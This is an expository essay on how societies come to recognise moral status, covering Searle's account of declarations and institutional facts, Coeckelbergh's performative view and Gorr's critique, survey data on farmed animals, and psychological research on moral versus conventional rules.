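# How societies come to recognise moral status: declarations, conventions and social contracts

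## What it means for a society to recognise moral status

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others have reasons to treat it in certain ways. Nearly everyone now agrees that adult human beings have moral status, but this agreement is recent. *The Grounds of Moral Status*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that societies have routinely denied moral status, or full moral status, to foreigners, racial minorities, women and disabled people. People still disagree about how much moral status human fetuses and great apes have. Philosophers have mostly asked what gives a being moral status. A related question, which draws more on history and social science, is how large numbers of people come to agree that some kind of being has it.

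Suppose a man kicks his neighbour's dog. The neighbour can complain that the dog is hers, that she is fond of it, and that she will have to pay the vet. If those were the only grounds for complaint, nobody could object when the man kicked a stray. People who think the dog has moral status see a further reason against the kick, which concerns the dog's own pain and would remain if the dog had no owner. *Moral Status* (2022) similarly holds that whoever violates the interests of an animal with moral status wrongs the animal herself, not merely the people who own or love her.

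Decent treatment is therefore weaker evidence that a society recognises moral status than it may seem. *The Moral Status of Animals*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes Immanuel Kant's view that a man who shoots his dog once it is too old to work fails in no duty to the dog. Kant still condemned the shooting, because he believed that a man who is cruel to animals becomes hard in his dealings with people. A society that shared his view could be free of cruelty to dogs for people's sake, without recognising that dogs have moral status.

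A being that has moral status is a moral patient, whether or not it can act morally. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (Pasandi and Pasandi, 2026), a paper on the standing of AI systems, draws the usual distinction between moral patients, which can receive moral consideration, and moral agents, which can make moral choices. Most adults are both, while a newborn child is a moral patient but not yet an agent.

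Many philosophers also think that moral status comes in degrees, and they distinguish whether a being counts at all (its "considerability") from how much it counts (its "significance"). They disagree about what it means for a being to count. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total good they produce, take it to mean that the being's pleasures and pains are included in that total. Others take it to mean that there are reasons to act for the being's sake that may conflict with what would be best overall, and that anyone who ignores those reasons wrongs the being. These philosophers place full moral status at the top of the scale, where there is a very strong presumption against killing the being, even to save several others. So two societies might both recognise that pigs have moral status, but one might mean only that farmers should stun them before slaughter.

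### Three questions

It is easy to run together three things one might ask about, say, pigs:

1. Do pigs have moral status?
2. Does a given society recognise that they do?
3. If it does, how did that recognition come about?

These questions can have different answers. Most people today would say that enslaved people in the eighteenth century had full moral status (yes to the first question) but that the societies which enslaved them did not recognise it (no to the second). A society could also make the opposite mistake by worshipping and protecting a statue that has no interests for anyone to harm. And somebody could settle the first two questions about pigs without knowing how to answer the third.

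The third question is the main subject here. The first comes up again near the end, because some philosophers deny that it is separate from the second. On their view, a being's moral status consists in a community's recognition of it, not in anything like the capacity to suffer. If they are right, the slave society above was not mistaken about anything, which is hard to accept. But the view is worth considering once it is clearer how recognition works.

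### The parts of collective recognition

Collective recognition, as the term will be used from here on, is a state of a society in which most members treat a kind of being as having moral status and expect others to do so. Nobody can observe that state directly. What one can observe is a handful of things that usually go with it:

- private belief, or what people think when nobody is listening;
- conduct, or what they do and buy;
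- blame, or whether they reproach and shun those who mistreat the being;
- expectations about others, or what each person supposes that the rest do and approve of;
- law.

When people recognise one another's moral status, the five mostly occur together. Almost everyone believes it is wrong to kill a stranger for his coat, hardly anyone does it, people are horrified by those who do, everyone expects everyone else to feel the same, and the courts punish it. Someone who considered only this example could mistake the five for one thing.

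Collective recognition of moral status depends on what people expect of each other as well as what they believe. Everyone in a town might privately believe that pigs matter for their own sake, but assume that the others would laugh at the idea. If nobody speaks up or changes what they eat as a result, the town does not collectively recognise the moral status of pigs, even though everyone in it believes that pigs matter.

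### Farmed animals as a case of partial recognition

The parts of recognition can diverge widely, as they do for farmed animals. In 2017 the Sentience Institute, a US research group, surveyed about 1,100 American adults. Among those who gave an opinion, 87.3% agreed that farmed animals have roughly the same ability to feel pain and discomfort as humans, and 69.6% felt some discomfort at the way the food industry uses animals. This discomfort is closer to a belief about moral status, since someone could accept that animals feel pain without caring about it. The discomfort also seems to be stable. Ladak and Anthis (2021), in *Animals, Food, and Technology (AFT) Survey*, found that a majority felt it in 2020, as in 2017 and 2019.

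People's conduct lags well behind their stated beliefs. In the same 2017 survey, 54% said they were trying to eat fewer animal products, but this measures what they intend rather than what they eat. Eating meat does not by itself contradict a belief that animals have moral status, since a person may think that animals count for less than humans, or that a painless death does them little harm. This reasoning is harder to apply to farming practices that people themselves disapprove of. The research group Faunalytics asked 1,049 Americans about specific practices in a survey neutrally titled "Opinions on Farming Practices". Sentient Media reported that 84% disapproved of grinding male chicks alive, 82% of cutting hens' beaks and 76% of taking calves from their mothers at birth. These practices are standard, and industrial facilities raise nearly all American livestock, so most of the people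 who disapprove are presumably buying the products.

In the Sentience Institute's survey, 97.5% of those with an opinion agreed that whether to eat animals is a personal choice and that nobody has the right to tell them which option to take. People don't regard setting fire to a cat as a personal choice. Some respondents may have been objecting only to being told what to do, but agreement this broad still suggests that people don't generally hold one another to account over farmed animals.

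Polls that ask people for their own opinions cannot measure what they expect of others. The answer about personal choice gives an indirect hint, since people who claim that freedom for themselves can hardly count on their neighbours to abstain. To measure these expectations directly, pollsters would have to ask respondents to guess how others had answered, then compare the guesses with the actual answers.

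In law, animals are property. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American campaign group, has asked the New York courts to treat particular chimpanzees as legal persons. It chose chimpanzees because their cognitive abilities made them a good test case; pigs and hens would be a harder one. The law can also lag behind public belief on smaller matters. In a British poll of 2,050 adults, published in the Conservative Animal Welfare Foundation's *CAWF National Polling Report 2026*, 55% had never heard of farrowing crates, the cages that confine a sow around the time she gives birth. After reading a factual description, 51% said that the law should prohibit them. The foundation, which campaigns on the issue, concedes that farm animal welfare is not a leading day-to-day political priority for most voters. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 1,963 people in the UK, 83% thought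 that lobsters can feel pain, but the animal welfare bill then under discussion covered only vertebrates.

In the 2017 American survey, 49% supported a ban on factory farming and 47% a ban on slaughterhouses. Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses animal charities, remarked that these figures seem to contradict the 97% who called eating animals a personal choice. The results may both be true, since a person can want a rule that binds everyone while resenting a neighbour who tells him to go first, as people do with taxes. But a later retest suggests that the survey overstated support for a ban. *Does the US public support radical action against factory farming* reports 15.7% support for a slaughterhouse ban among 2,698 Americans who were given arguments about it and asked for their reasons. Rethink Priorities, which ran the retest, warns that answers to broad questions may not reveal support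 for an actual policy.

Milder proposals do better. Faunalytics' *Political Animals?* showed American voters fictional candidates with varying policies and estimated how much each policy helped. A candidate who proposed stronger regulation of farm animal welfare could expect 61% of the vote in a two-person race, other things equal. One who proposed public investment in cultivated meat, which is grown from cells without slaughter, could expect 45%. These voters seem willing to have the state protect farmed animals somewhat better, but much less willing to have it help replace them.

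Farmed animals therefore have partial recognition. Nearly everyone believes that they suffer and many people are uneasy about their treatment, but conduct has changed little, blame is almost absent and the law protects them as a kind of property. There is no exact date when American or British society "recognised" them. Anyone explaining recognition also has to specify which part they are explaining, because a legislature can change the law in an afternoon, while what people expect of their neighbours usually changes more slowly.

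### Facts that depend on attitudes

Claims about collective recognition can be more than matters of opinion, even though such recognition consists largely of attitudes. The American philosopher John Searle spent much of his career explaining why. *Social Ontology* (Searle 2006) starts with what philosophers call brute facts, which would hold even if there had never been any conscious agents, such as the gravitational attraction between the earth and the moon. A social fact, by contrast, involves what Searle calls collective intentionality, in which two or more agents believe, want or intend something together. This requires neither language nor humans, since wolves hunting together as a pack also have it.

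Institutional facts are a subclass of social facts, and money is the standard example. In an exchange with Searle titled *The Construction of Social Reality*, the philosopher Barry Smith summarises an institutional fact as a brute fact plus an assigned function. Searle gives the example of a village that builds a wall to keep people out. Over the years the wall decays to a line of stones that anyone could step across. If people go on treating the line as a boundary they are not supposed to cross, it still keeps them out, because they accept that it has a certain status. Searle calls this kind of role a "status function". The status brings rights and duties, which give people reasons to act that do not depend on what they happen to want.

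Nothing in the chemistry of a $20 bill makes it money, and it would cease to be money if people stopped regarding such bills as money. Yet someone who believes that a genuine $20 bill is worthless is wrong. Searle explains this by separating two senses of "objective". A statement is objective in the first sense if its truth does not depend on the attitudes of whoever is judging it. "Rembrandt was born in 1606" is objective in this sense, but "Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens" is not. A thing is objective in the second sense if it exists independently of anyone's attitudes and feelings, as a mountain does. The statement that the bill is worth $20 is objective in the first sense, but the bill's value is not objective in the second. That value depends on everybody's attitudes taken together, and hardly at all on any one person's.

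The same holds for collective recognition. On any theory of moral status, whether Britain recognises the moral status of dogs depends on what British people think and do, but a visitor can still be wrong about it.

Saying that the dog's moral status is itself like the value of the bill is a much bolder step. Both give people reasons to act, but a reviewer of Searle in The New York Review of Books observes that a person in pain is not in pain because others have chosen to assign him that status. If moral status rests on something like pain, people could not confer it by agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that the reasons that come with moral status are supposed to bind every moral agent, even an intelligent Martian. By contrast, the Martian would have no reason to respect a $20 bill until he joined the economy.

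### The candidate explanations

There are four main accounts of how collective recognition comes about. In the first, people create it by declaration. Someone says that a kind of being has moral status and, if the declaration succeeds, makes it so by saying it, much as an employer ends a job by saying "You are fired". The second account appeals to convention, a regularity that people follow because others do, where another regularity would have served about as well. The philosopher David Lewis developed the classic theory of convention, and *Searle on social ontology* (2011) cites his work as a reason to think that a group can live by norms nobody has ever put into words. Social contract accounts derive the rules about who counts from an agreement, which may be actual, tacit or merely one that reasonable people would make. The fourth account attributes recognition to argument and protest.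 Some people come to think that a being already has moral status, and they persuade, shame or pressure the rest until most of them act accordingly.

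## How a declaration is supposed to create moral status

At a wedding, the officiant says "I now pronounce you husband and wife", and a guest whispers to a latecomer, "They're husband and wife now." Both utterances have the same content, but the speakers use it differently. The guest is making an assertion, which presents something as true and commits the speaker to its truth. If the groom left at the last moment and the guest missed it, the guest is wrong. The officiant is making a declaration, which makes its own content true if it succeeds. She can't be reporting a marriage, because there was none before she spoke.

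Philosophers of language say the two utterances differ in "force". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* points out that an utterance's content does not determine its force, since "You'll be more punctual in the future" could be a prediction or an order. In 1975, Searle classified speech acts partly by how the words are supposed to match the world. Someone who asserts something tries to make her words match the world as it is. An order is meant to get the hearer to make the world match the words, and a promise is meant to get the speaker to do so. The officiant does both at once, since she makes the world match her words by describing it as though it already did.

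A declaration can look exactly like an assertion. American banknotes carry the sentence "This note is legal tender for all debts public and private", which reads like a statement of fact. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, classes it as a declaration, because the officials who issue the note make it legal tender by saying that it is. If claims about moral status are declarations, most of them must also look like assertions, since hardly anybody says "I hereby confer moral status on pigs".

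Some utterances are both assertions and declarations. A baseball umpire who calls a runner out is making a factual claim that may be false. But if the call stands, the runner is out for the purposes of the game, whatever happened at the base. A judge's verdict of "guilty" works similarly. Searle explains that arguments about the facts have to stop at some point, so institutions give certain people the power to end them.

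Except in a few special cases, such as naming something, a declaration takes effect only within an institution, and only if the speaker has the right role in it. For example, a wedding guest cannot marry a couple by saying the officiant's words.

### From "counts as" to rights and duties

Searle's account of institutions starts from the formula "X counts as Y in context C". X is a thing, person or event, Y is the status it acquires, and C is the setting in which it has that status. For example, kicking a ball into a net counts as a goal in a game of football. The formula can also be applied repeatedly, with the Y of one step becoming the X of the next. Certain noises count as an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, making that promise counts as entering a contract, and entering that contract may count as getting married.

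The formula takes effect only when people collectively accept it. X then has a status function, as the villagers' line of stones did. Searle contrasts money with a knife, which cuts because of its shape and would cut just as well if everyone forgot what it was for. He also observes that his dog can watch a man carry a ball across a line but cannot see him score a touchdown. Nothing physical in the scene makes it a touchdown, so to see one the dog would have to represent the man's crossing the line as something more than it physically is. Searle thinks that a status like this exists only if people represent it, and that representing it takes language, or at least symbols of some kind.

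Rights and duties come with the status. A landowner, for example, may keep others off her land and must pay tax on it. Searle calls these rights and duties "deontic powers". They give people reasons to act that don't depend on what they want. A man who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to give it even if he would rather go to a museum. Likewise, someone who thinks that dogs have moral status thinks that everyone has a reason not to kick them, including people who don't like dogs.

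A status also has to be maintained. Searle says that introducing the president as "the president" helps to keep the president in office, even though nobody in the room would call the introduction a declaration. This is why people who want to change a society often start with its vocabulary. The Russian revolutionaries wanted everyone to say "comrade" instead of the old forms of address because the old forms maintained the old ranks.

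### The claim that declarations create every institution

In his 1995 book, Searle held that institutional facts come from rules of the form "X counts as Y" that a community accepts. He later noticed cases that such rules do not cover. Suppose some colleagues keep putting off decisions until Sally arrives. They have made Sally the boss, although they have no rule that people like her count as bosses. A company must have an address and officers, but no building or group of people is the company, so its founders create it without any X for the status to attach to.

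These cases led Searle to a simpler and bolder theory, published in 2010, in which declarations create all institutional facts except language. Tsohatzidis explains in his review of *Making the Social World* that Searle now regards each of the old rules as a "standing declaration", which settles in advance the status of anything that meets its conditions. Searle exempts language because people would already have needed a language to make the declaration that created it, and so on without end.

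On Searle's account, people can create a status without declaring it aloud. If Sally's colleagues represent her as the boss in how they talk and behave, and this makes her the boss, then their representations have the logical form of a declaration, even if nobody ever says "Sally is the boss". This makes his claim harder to refute than it looks, though it may also explain less about how institutions begin.

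Tsohatzidis objects that a standing declaration only sets the conditions for getting a status. A society can have a rule for divorce even if nobody has divorced. A player can't score a touchdown by announcing one, because he has to get the ball over the line. This is a good objection to the claim that declarations create *every* institutional fact, but it has little force against declarations of moral status, because if a society had a standing declaration that pigs matter, no pig would have to do anything further.

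Searle thinks human rights already have this structure. Most rights come from a person's place in an institution, as an owner, a spouse or a graduate. Human rights are odd because people get them just by being human, an idea he thinks emerged in its present form only around the European Enlightenment. He also thinks a society that accepts such a right can still ask whether it should, because human rights need to be justified by a theory of human nature and a view about which parts of it are valuable. For instance, he defends free speech on the grounds that humans are essentially creatures that perform speech acts and that it is good for them to do so freely.

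### Coeckelbergh's performative view

In 2023 Mark Coeckelbergh, in *How to do robots with words*, applied these ideas to moral status. Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, was arguing against what he calls the "properties approach", which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, lay out in three steps. Applied to pigs, the steps are:

1. Being able to suffer is enough for moral status.
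2. Pigs are able to suffer.
3. So pigs have moral status.

Whoever concludes from this argument that pigs have moral status is reporting something that was already true. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh think that people usually work in the opposite order. They first treat some beings as though they matter, then "find" the property that justifies it. That may well be how people form these beliefs, but a belief formed this way can still be correct. More argument is needed to show that the status itself depends on how people treat the being.

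Coeckelbergh looks for that argument in the philosophy of language. The British philosopher J. L. Austin pointed out that some utterances perform an act, such as a bride's or groom's words at a wedding. He also distinguished the act a speaker performs in saying something from the effects she has by saying it. Coeckelbergh applies this to the claim that refugees have human rights. A politician who makes the claim may be granting refugees those rights, and she is also trying to get other people to protect them. Treating her words only as a description of refugees would leave out most of what she is doing.

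Searle's theory explains how declaring something can make it a social fact. Coeckelbergh applies this to moral status, suggesting that people create a being's moral status with "moral status declarations", just as they create money by declaring that certain pieces of paper count as money. His main example is human rights. Written declarations and the ceremonies around them make it a social fact that all humans have these rights, and people can then appeal to their rights when a government violates them.

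The third ingredient comes from the American philosopher Judith Butler and concerns what happens after the ceremony. In *Performative Acts and Gender Constitution*, Butler (1988) argued that gender comes from "a stylized repetition of acts", including gestures, movements and ways of dressing, and is not an inner core that a person's behaviour expresses. It is real only as far as people perform it. People don't invent these acts from nothing, and Butler compared gender to a script that outlives the actors who use it but needs actors to make it real again each time.

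Coeckelbergh concludes from this that acts other than speech can help to create moral status, and that people have to keep performing them. If officials routinely turn refugees away and nobody appeals to the refugees' rights, the words in the treaty have very little effect. Similarly, he says that an animal's "moral status" means hardly anything unless people speak and act on its behalf when someone is abusing it.

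Searle agrees with Butler that institutions need upkeep, but he thinks an obligation, once created, stays in force even while everybody is asleep. It is harder to say what Butler's theory implies about a status that nobody is performing at the moment. They also differ about the speaker. Searle sees the officiant as a person with her own intentions who uses an institution, whereas Butler thinks the performances partly make the performer who she is.

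### The weak and the strong version

Coeckelbergh distinguishes a weak version of his view from a strong one. The weak version describes how people give beings a place in their moral life. Through speech and other performances, people make it a social fact that their society treats refugees, or dogs, as mattering. Whether these beings really matter is a separate question that no performance can settle. The strong version holds that moral status is nothing more than the social facts people create through such performances, so there is no separate question.

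The weak version is a theory of collective recognition, and the strong version is a theory of moral status itself. A defender of the weak version can say that enslaved people had full moral status all along, and that the speeches and acts of abolitionists helped make that status a social fact. A defender of the strong version cannot say this, which is why critics accuse it of relativism.

Coeckelbergh doubts that anyone can stop at the weak version, though he finds it tempting. He argues that people have access to moral truths only through language. If language shapes everything they can know about human rights, it is not clear why its influence should be limited to the social side. He also points out that when someone insists that all humans have rights, whatever anyone says, her claim is itself a performance, because she is using it to try to get people to respect those rights.

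Neither of his arguments establishes the strong version. A woman who shouts "The ice is too thin!" is trying to get children off a pond, but her shouting doesn't affect whether the ice will hold. A claim about rights could likewise be an attempt to change how people behave and also be true independently of that attempt. The argument about access seems to prove too much, because people also use language to discuss and classify ice, and that is no reason to think language helps hold it up. Replying that rights, unlike ice, consist only in what people say and do would assume the strong version, which is the conclusion he needs to support.

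Coeckelbergh himself concludes more cautiously that words "at least co-create" moral status, and he and Gunkel were still using the same verb two years later. "Co-create" can cover quite different views, depending on what else helps create the status. If a pig's capacity to suffer helps create its moral status, then something outside language partly determines that status, and a defender of the properties approach might agree with much of the theory. If the only other contributors are people and practices, the view is the same as the strong version.

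### Gorr's reconstruction

The performative view still lacks an account of how saying something can make it so. Austin, Searle and Butler understand speech acts differently, and Coeckelbergh draws on all three without choosing between them. The philosopher Miriam Gorr (2024), in *Is Moral Status Done with Words?*, a reply to Coeckelbergh, fills the gap by reading his proposal through Searle. She reduces it to two theses:

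1. To claim that a being has moral status is to perform a declaration.
2. A successful declaration of this kind creates the institutional fact that the being has moral status.

Coeckelbergh wrote of "social" facts. Gorr calls them "institutional" instead, because a status that doesn't rest on a being's physical properties requires language, and Searle's social facts do not.

Either thesis could be true without the other. People might be able to create moral status by declaration even if almost everyone who talks about it is making assertions. Or everyone who talks about it might be trying to make a declaration and failing. Gorr rejects both theses.

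Her example is the sentence "Robots have moral status". It fits Searle's formula much as his own examples do:

| X | counts as Y | in context C | Rights and duties that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill from the Bureau of Engraving and Printing | Twenty dollars | The United States | The holder may pay with it |
| The winner of a presidential election | President | The United States | The president may veto laws and must give a yearly State of the Union message |
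| Robots | Morally considerable | A particular community | People have duties to robots, and robots may have claims on people |

Gorr does not specify C in her main example. A particular community is the natural choice, because Coeckelbergh's social facts hold within communities. On that reading, if someone successfully declares that robots have moral status, it is an institutional fact in that community that robots count, and even people who never cared about robots have duties to them. Like newborn children and unlike presidents, the robots need not acquire any duties of their own.

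The X in the last row is a kind of being, though in other cases it can be an individual, such as a president. Gorr considers using a single robot, such as Boston Dynamics' robot Spot, but chooses a type, such as all robots that look like animals. She follows the philosopher Mary Anne Warren, who understood claims about moral status as very general claims about how to treat beings of a certain sort. This matches how people normally reason. A farmer who grows fond of one pig and spares her from slaughter has done her a favour, but he hasn't credited her with moral status unless he would say the same of any other pig like her.

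In their relational approach, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh hold that a being's moral standing depends on its relation to us. A community might then declare that pigs kept as pets have moral status and that pigs kept for bacon do not. "Pet pigs" is still a kind, but it is defined by how people treat the pigs. On the properties approach, if a pet pig and a farmed pig can suffer equally, both must count.

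The formula would allow a community to give moral status even to toasters, and Gorr says explicitly that people could give it to anything if linguistic performances are all it takes. Coeckelbergh thinks there are limits in practice, because a claim has to make sense to a community before it can have much effect. He says most people today would probably ignore someone who claimed that some humans have no moral status. These limits come from what a community already knows and believes, so they give little protection to a being whose suffering the community has never taken seriously.

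### Why people fight over the words

In November 2021 the computer scientist Joanna Bryson criticised Coeckelbergh and a co-author on Twitter because their paper about the robot Sophia referred to its "citizenship" rather than its "honorary citizenship". Coeckelbergh thinks his view explains why such a small difference caused such a heated exchange. If the dispute had been about a fact, he argues, the parties could have looked up the answer and corrected each other. He thinks tempers rose because Bryson was trying to change how people talk about robots, and so what companies and governments do with them. He adds that he and his co-author were doing the same.

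Heated disagreement about moral status is poor evidence that declarations create it. People argue bitterly about whether a vaccine is safe because a lot depends on the answer, but nobody thinks that winning the argument makes the vaccine safe or dangerous.

The choice of words is better evidence. "Citizen" is the name of a status that carries rights and duties, so anyone who persuades a society to call a robot a citizen has gone some way towards getting it those rights. Calling it an "honorary" citizen removes most of them. Two people who agree on exactly how Sophia works could still have good reason to argue about which term to use. Searle's revolutionaries insisted on "comrade" for the same reason. Coeckelbergh concludes that people who discuss the moral status of animals or machines share some responsibility for the status those beings end up with. A philosopher who accepts only the weak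 version can agree with this without thinking that the discussion creates moral status itself.

The performative view is most convincing where there was little to discover. Rivers are one of Coeckelbergh's examples. Nobody could have found a river's rights by studying the water, so people who wanted rivers to have rights had to construct a framework for them through speech and other acts. He also mentions fish, since he thinks it unclear whether they feel pain. While it stays unclear, what people say about fish will affect how many of them suffer, if they can. But fish differ from rivers because biologists could establish that fish feel pain. Most people would then think that they had learned a reason to treat fish better, and that the reason had existed before anyone declared anything.

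## Why one person's declaration fails in moral discourse

Gorr argues that no individual can create moral status by declaring it. In her example, a neighbour tells a woman that toasters have moral status. The woman may laugh or ask him why he thinks so, but she doesn't come to owe her toaster anything. When an officiant pronounced her married, however, she took on new duties at once, whether or not she found the officiant convincing. Gorr's argument starts from what distinguishes the officiant from the neighbour.

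### Four conditions for a declaration

The officiant's words have no special power of their own. In *How Performatives Work*, which he first published in 1989, Searle gives four conditions that a declaration must meet if it is to change institutional reality:

1. There is an institution beyond language itself, such as marriage or the law.
2. The speaker, and sometimes the hearer, has a special position in that institution.
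3. A special convention makes certain sentences count as declarations within it.
4. The speaker intends her words to create the fact that they describe.

A wedding guest who pronounces the couple married fails the second condition. An officiant who says only "Good luck, you two" fails the third, and one who is rehearsing the ceremony fails the fourth.

Gorr leaves open whether there is an institution of morality in which the declaration "Robots have moral status" could work. The answer depends on what counts as an institution. Ludwig (2020), in *The Social Construction of Legal Norms*, distinguishes stable shared practices, such as a language or a system of barter, from sets of interlocking roles, such as a university or a government. The officiant's declaration needs something more like a university, where particular people hold particular offices. Morality seems more like a language. English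 has rules that speakers can break, but no official decides what its words mean.

Gorr sees the main difficulty in the second and third conditions. Offices depend on acceptance just as money does, and on Ludwig's account a chief executive can direct her staff only because they are ready to act on her directions. Nobody is ready to take on duties to robots because a certain person says so. Fame doesn't give a person that authority either. *Animal Liberation* made the philosopher Peter Singer a prominent advocate for animals, but he had no authority to overrule other philosophers, such as R. G. Frey, who, as Gorr points out, were arguing at the time that animals have no moral status.

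The third condition fails because hearers have no reason to take the sentence as a declaration. When someone says "I order you to leave", the verb names the act she is performing, which is what Searle means by a performative sentence. "Robots have moral status" contains no such verb. "You're out" doesn't either, but baseball players know by convention what an umpire is doing when he says it. There is no such convention for the sentence about robots, so people treat it as a claim they may dispute.

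The fourth condition concerns intention. Coeckelbergh thinks that robot ethicists such as Bryson help to create the moral statuses they discuss, even though they deny it. Gorr replies that nobody makes a declaration by accident, so a writer who meant only to persuade her readers of a truth has not declared anything. This objection is narrower than the others, because Coeckelbergh could say that people help to create moral status without intending to, as they do with gender in Butler's theory. But he would then have to explain how these unintended acts create it, because he could no longer rely on Searle's account of declarations.

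### If everyone could declare

Gorr argues that the neighbour's declaration would fail even if declaring moral status required no special position and everyone had equal authority to do it. People disagree about almost every moral subject, so no such fact could arise. She gives the example of a mother who declares that her newborn is called Mary while the father declares that the baby is called Jane. If both have full authority and neither gives way, the baby has no settled name.

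This argument assumes that a declaration against moral status would have as much force as one in favour. A community could instead let anyone confer moral status and nobody remove it, so that opposed declarations would not cancel out. But then the neighbour could impose duties to toasters on everyone in the country, and anyone else could add duties to other objects. It is hard to see why people would accept such a rule or keep obeying it for long.

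Some cases also involve no disagreement. Almost everyone thinks that newborn children matter, so nobody would cancel a declaration that they do. But the declaration would change nothing, because people would already recognise that newborns matter.

### Reasons instead of rank

Gorr also objects that people accept moral claims only as far as someone can justify them. She cites the philosopher David DeGrazia, who regards a claim about moral status as dogma if the speaker cannot explain why it holds. A declaration, by contrast, can take effect without a justification. If a boss tells an employee "You're fired" and refuses to say why, the employee has still lost her job. But if the neighbour refuses to say why toasters matter, nobody has any reason to accept his claim.

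This is too strong as a description of how people form beliefs. Most people who think dogs matter have never heard an argument for it, and parents don't need an argument to think their children matter. It is more plausible as a rule about challenges. When someone disputes a moral claim, the speaker owes that person a reason, and "because I say so" is not one. This weaker rule is enough for Gorr's purpose, because it means that a speaker cannot settle a dispute about moral status by declaration, the way an umpire can settle a dispute about a runner.

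The argument so far is about the conventions of moral discourse, and philosophers could be wrong about what those are. Psychologists have spent decades studying a closely related question by asking people whether an authority can make a wrong act all right.

### What a teacher can change

The American psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues began these experiments in the 1970s. They describe an act to a child, ask whether it is wrong, and then ask whether it would still be wrong if the teacher said there was no rule against it. They also ask how bad the act is, whether it would be wrong in other places, and why. Turiel expected people to distinguish conventional rules, which an authority can suspend, from moral rules, which it can't. The rule against talking out of turn in class is conventional, and the rule against hitting is moral.

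MoralEdK12's *Social Domain Theory*, a page by Turiel's collaborator Larry Nucci, includes an interview with a four-year-old girl about two things she had just seen at preschool. When a boy hit another child too hard, she said it was against the rules but would be wrong even without a rule, because the other child could get hurt and start to cry. She said that some children's noisiness was also against the rules, but would be all right if there were no rule.

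In *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, Nucci and Turiel (1976) describe collecting such judgments from children aged three to five at ten preschools around Santa Cruz, California. One researcher recorded each misdeed and how people responded to it, while another interviewed a child who had seen it. If the child said the act would be wrong even without a rule, they counted her as treating it as moral. A judge who did not know their hypothesis separately sorted written descriptions of the incidents, classing an incident as moral if someone suffered an injury, a loss or some other injustice, and as conventional if it only upset the social order, as when a child jumped rope indoors. The children agreed with the judge on 43 of 46 incidents. In the full study (Nucci and Turiel 1978), the children's view of the incidents matched the researchers' classification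 in 83% of cases.

The preliminary report also records who responded to the misdeeds. Adults dealt with nearly all the breaches of convention, mostly by telling the child what to do. Other children responded to more than four-fifths of the moral incidents, and the child who responded was almost always the victim, who might cry, complain or hit back. This difference follows partly from the definitions, since only the moral incidents had victims. But the adults reacted about equally strongly to both, so the children are unlikely to have learned the distinction from how cross the teachers got. They may have learned that hitting is wrong largely from other three- and four-year-olds, who have no authority.

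Later researchers found a similar pattern in children and adults of many nationalities and religions. If it holds generally, it supports Gorr, because a child who thinks that even her teacher cannot make hitting all right is unlikely to think that a neighbour can create or abolish moral duties by announcing them.

### Harder cases than hitting and hair-pulling

The harmful acts in this research came almost entirely from the playground, even when the people answering were murderers in prison. Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, tried a wider range on 1,635 adults, who took part online. Each participant read two versions of a scenario and said of each whether the act was OK. In one scenario a teacher spanks a disruptive boy who keeps hitting other children. In one version the law and the school's principal forbid spanking, and in the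 other they allow it. Six sets of scenarios varied in this way:

| Act | Said it was OK when not prohibited | Said it was OK when prohibited |
|---|---|---|
| Physically abusing commandos in interrogation training | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

Many participants evidently changed their verdict on a harmful act because an authority had permitted or forbidden it. Kelly and colleagues conclude that people do not reliably treat a rule as independent of authority when breaking it causes harm. The exact percentages may be imprecise, because the participants were volunteers and the order in which they read the two versions affected their answers to most of the scenarios.

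If a Pentagon order can settle whether it is wrong to bruise a trainee, authorities have more moral power than Gorr allows. But some participants may have thought that rough training is acceptable in itself and that disobeying orders is not. On that view, the order gives the sergeant a new reason to stop without changing how much the trainee's pain matters. Permission also had a limited effect, since 85% still rejected the abuse of prisoners when nobody had prohibited it.

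A more important limit is that everyone in these scenarios already has moral status. Someone can think the teacher may spank the boy if the law allows it without thinking that the law decides whether the boy matters. To test Gorr's premise directly, researchers would have to ask, for example, whether tormenting stray dogs would be all right if the government announced that dogs have no moral status.

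The scenarios about slavery come closer to this, because a society that enslaves people denies them full moral status. Participants read that slaves were an important part of the economic and social system of ancient Greece and Rome, or, in another version, that they were important to the economy of the American South. Only 11% said slavery was OK in the ancient world, and 7% said it was OK in the South. Kelly and colleagues stress this statistically significant difference. It matters more to the question of whether authority can settle moral status that about nine in ten participants condemned slavery even in societies that had built it into their laws and customs.

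### Which rights an authority can withdraw

Paulo Sousa and two colleagues later repeated part of the study and proposed a narrower rule. They suggested that people treat a harmful act as wrong, whatever the authorities say, when they see it as an injustice or a violation of someone's rights. Some effects were smaller in their replication. Only 3% of participants condemned a whipping that an authority had forbidden but accepted one that it had allowed, compared with 17.5% in the original study. The results for commando training were identical, and those for the abuse of prisoners nearly so.

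In their reply *On the Morality of Harm* (2009), Stich, Fessler and Kelly object that people believe in two different sorts of rights. Fifteen-year-olds in New Zealand then had a right to a driving licence if they passed the test, and everyone understood that parliament could take that right away by raising the minimum age. Many people also believe in inalienable rights, which no authority can take away. Someone who thinks an act violates an inalienable right will naturally deny that an authority can make the act acceptable. Stich and colleagues remark that an experiment with this result shows only that people are not seriously irrational.

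Their objection makes Gorr's premise more precise. If people thought of moral status as they think of a driving licence, authority over it would be easy to understand. The answers about slavery suggest that most people don't think of human beings' moral status this way. Those answers are weaker evidence of how people think about animals, and no evidence of how they think about robots, whose moral status hardly anyone has had reason to think about.

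### Rules that do not concern harm

Evidence from other communities has also weakened Turiel's theory. Kelly and colleagues cite Mordecai Nisan's study of children in traditional Arab villages in Israel, who gave mostly "moral" answers about every misdeed he described, including mixed-sex bathing and calling a teacher by his first name. In research by Jonathan Haidt and colleagues, poorer participants in Brazil and the United States thought it was seriously morally wrong to privately clean a toilet with the national flag. Orthodox Jewish children in the United States said authorities could not change some religious rules that had nothing to do with harm. Nichols (2002) found that Americans treated disgusting table manners, such as spitting, much as they treated moral violations.

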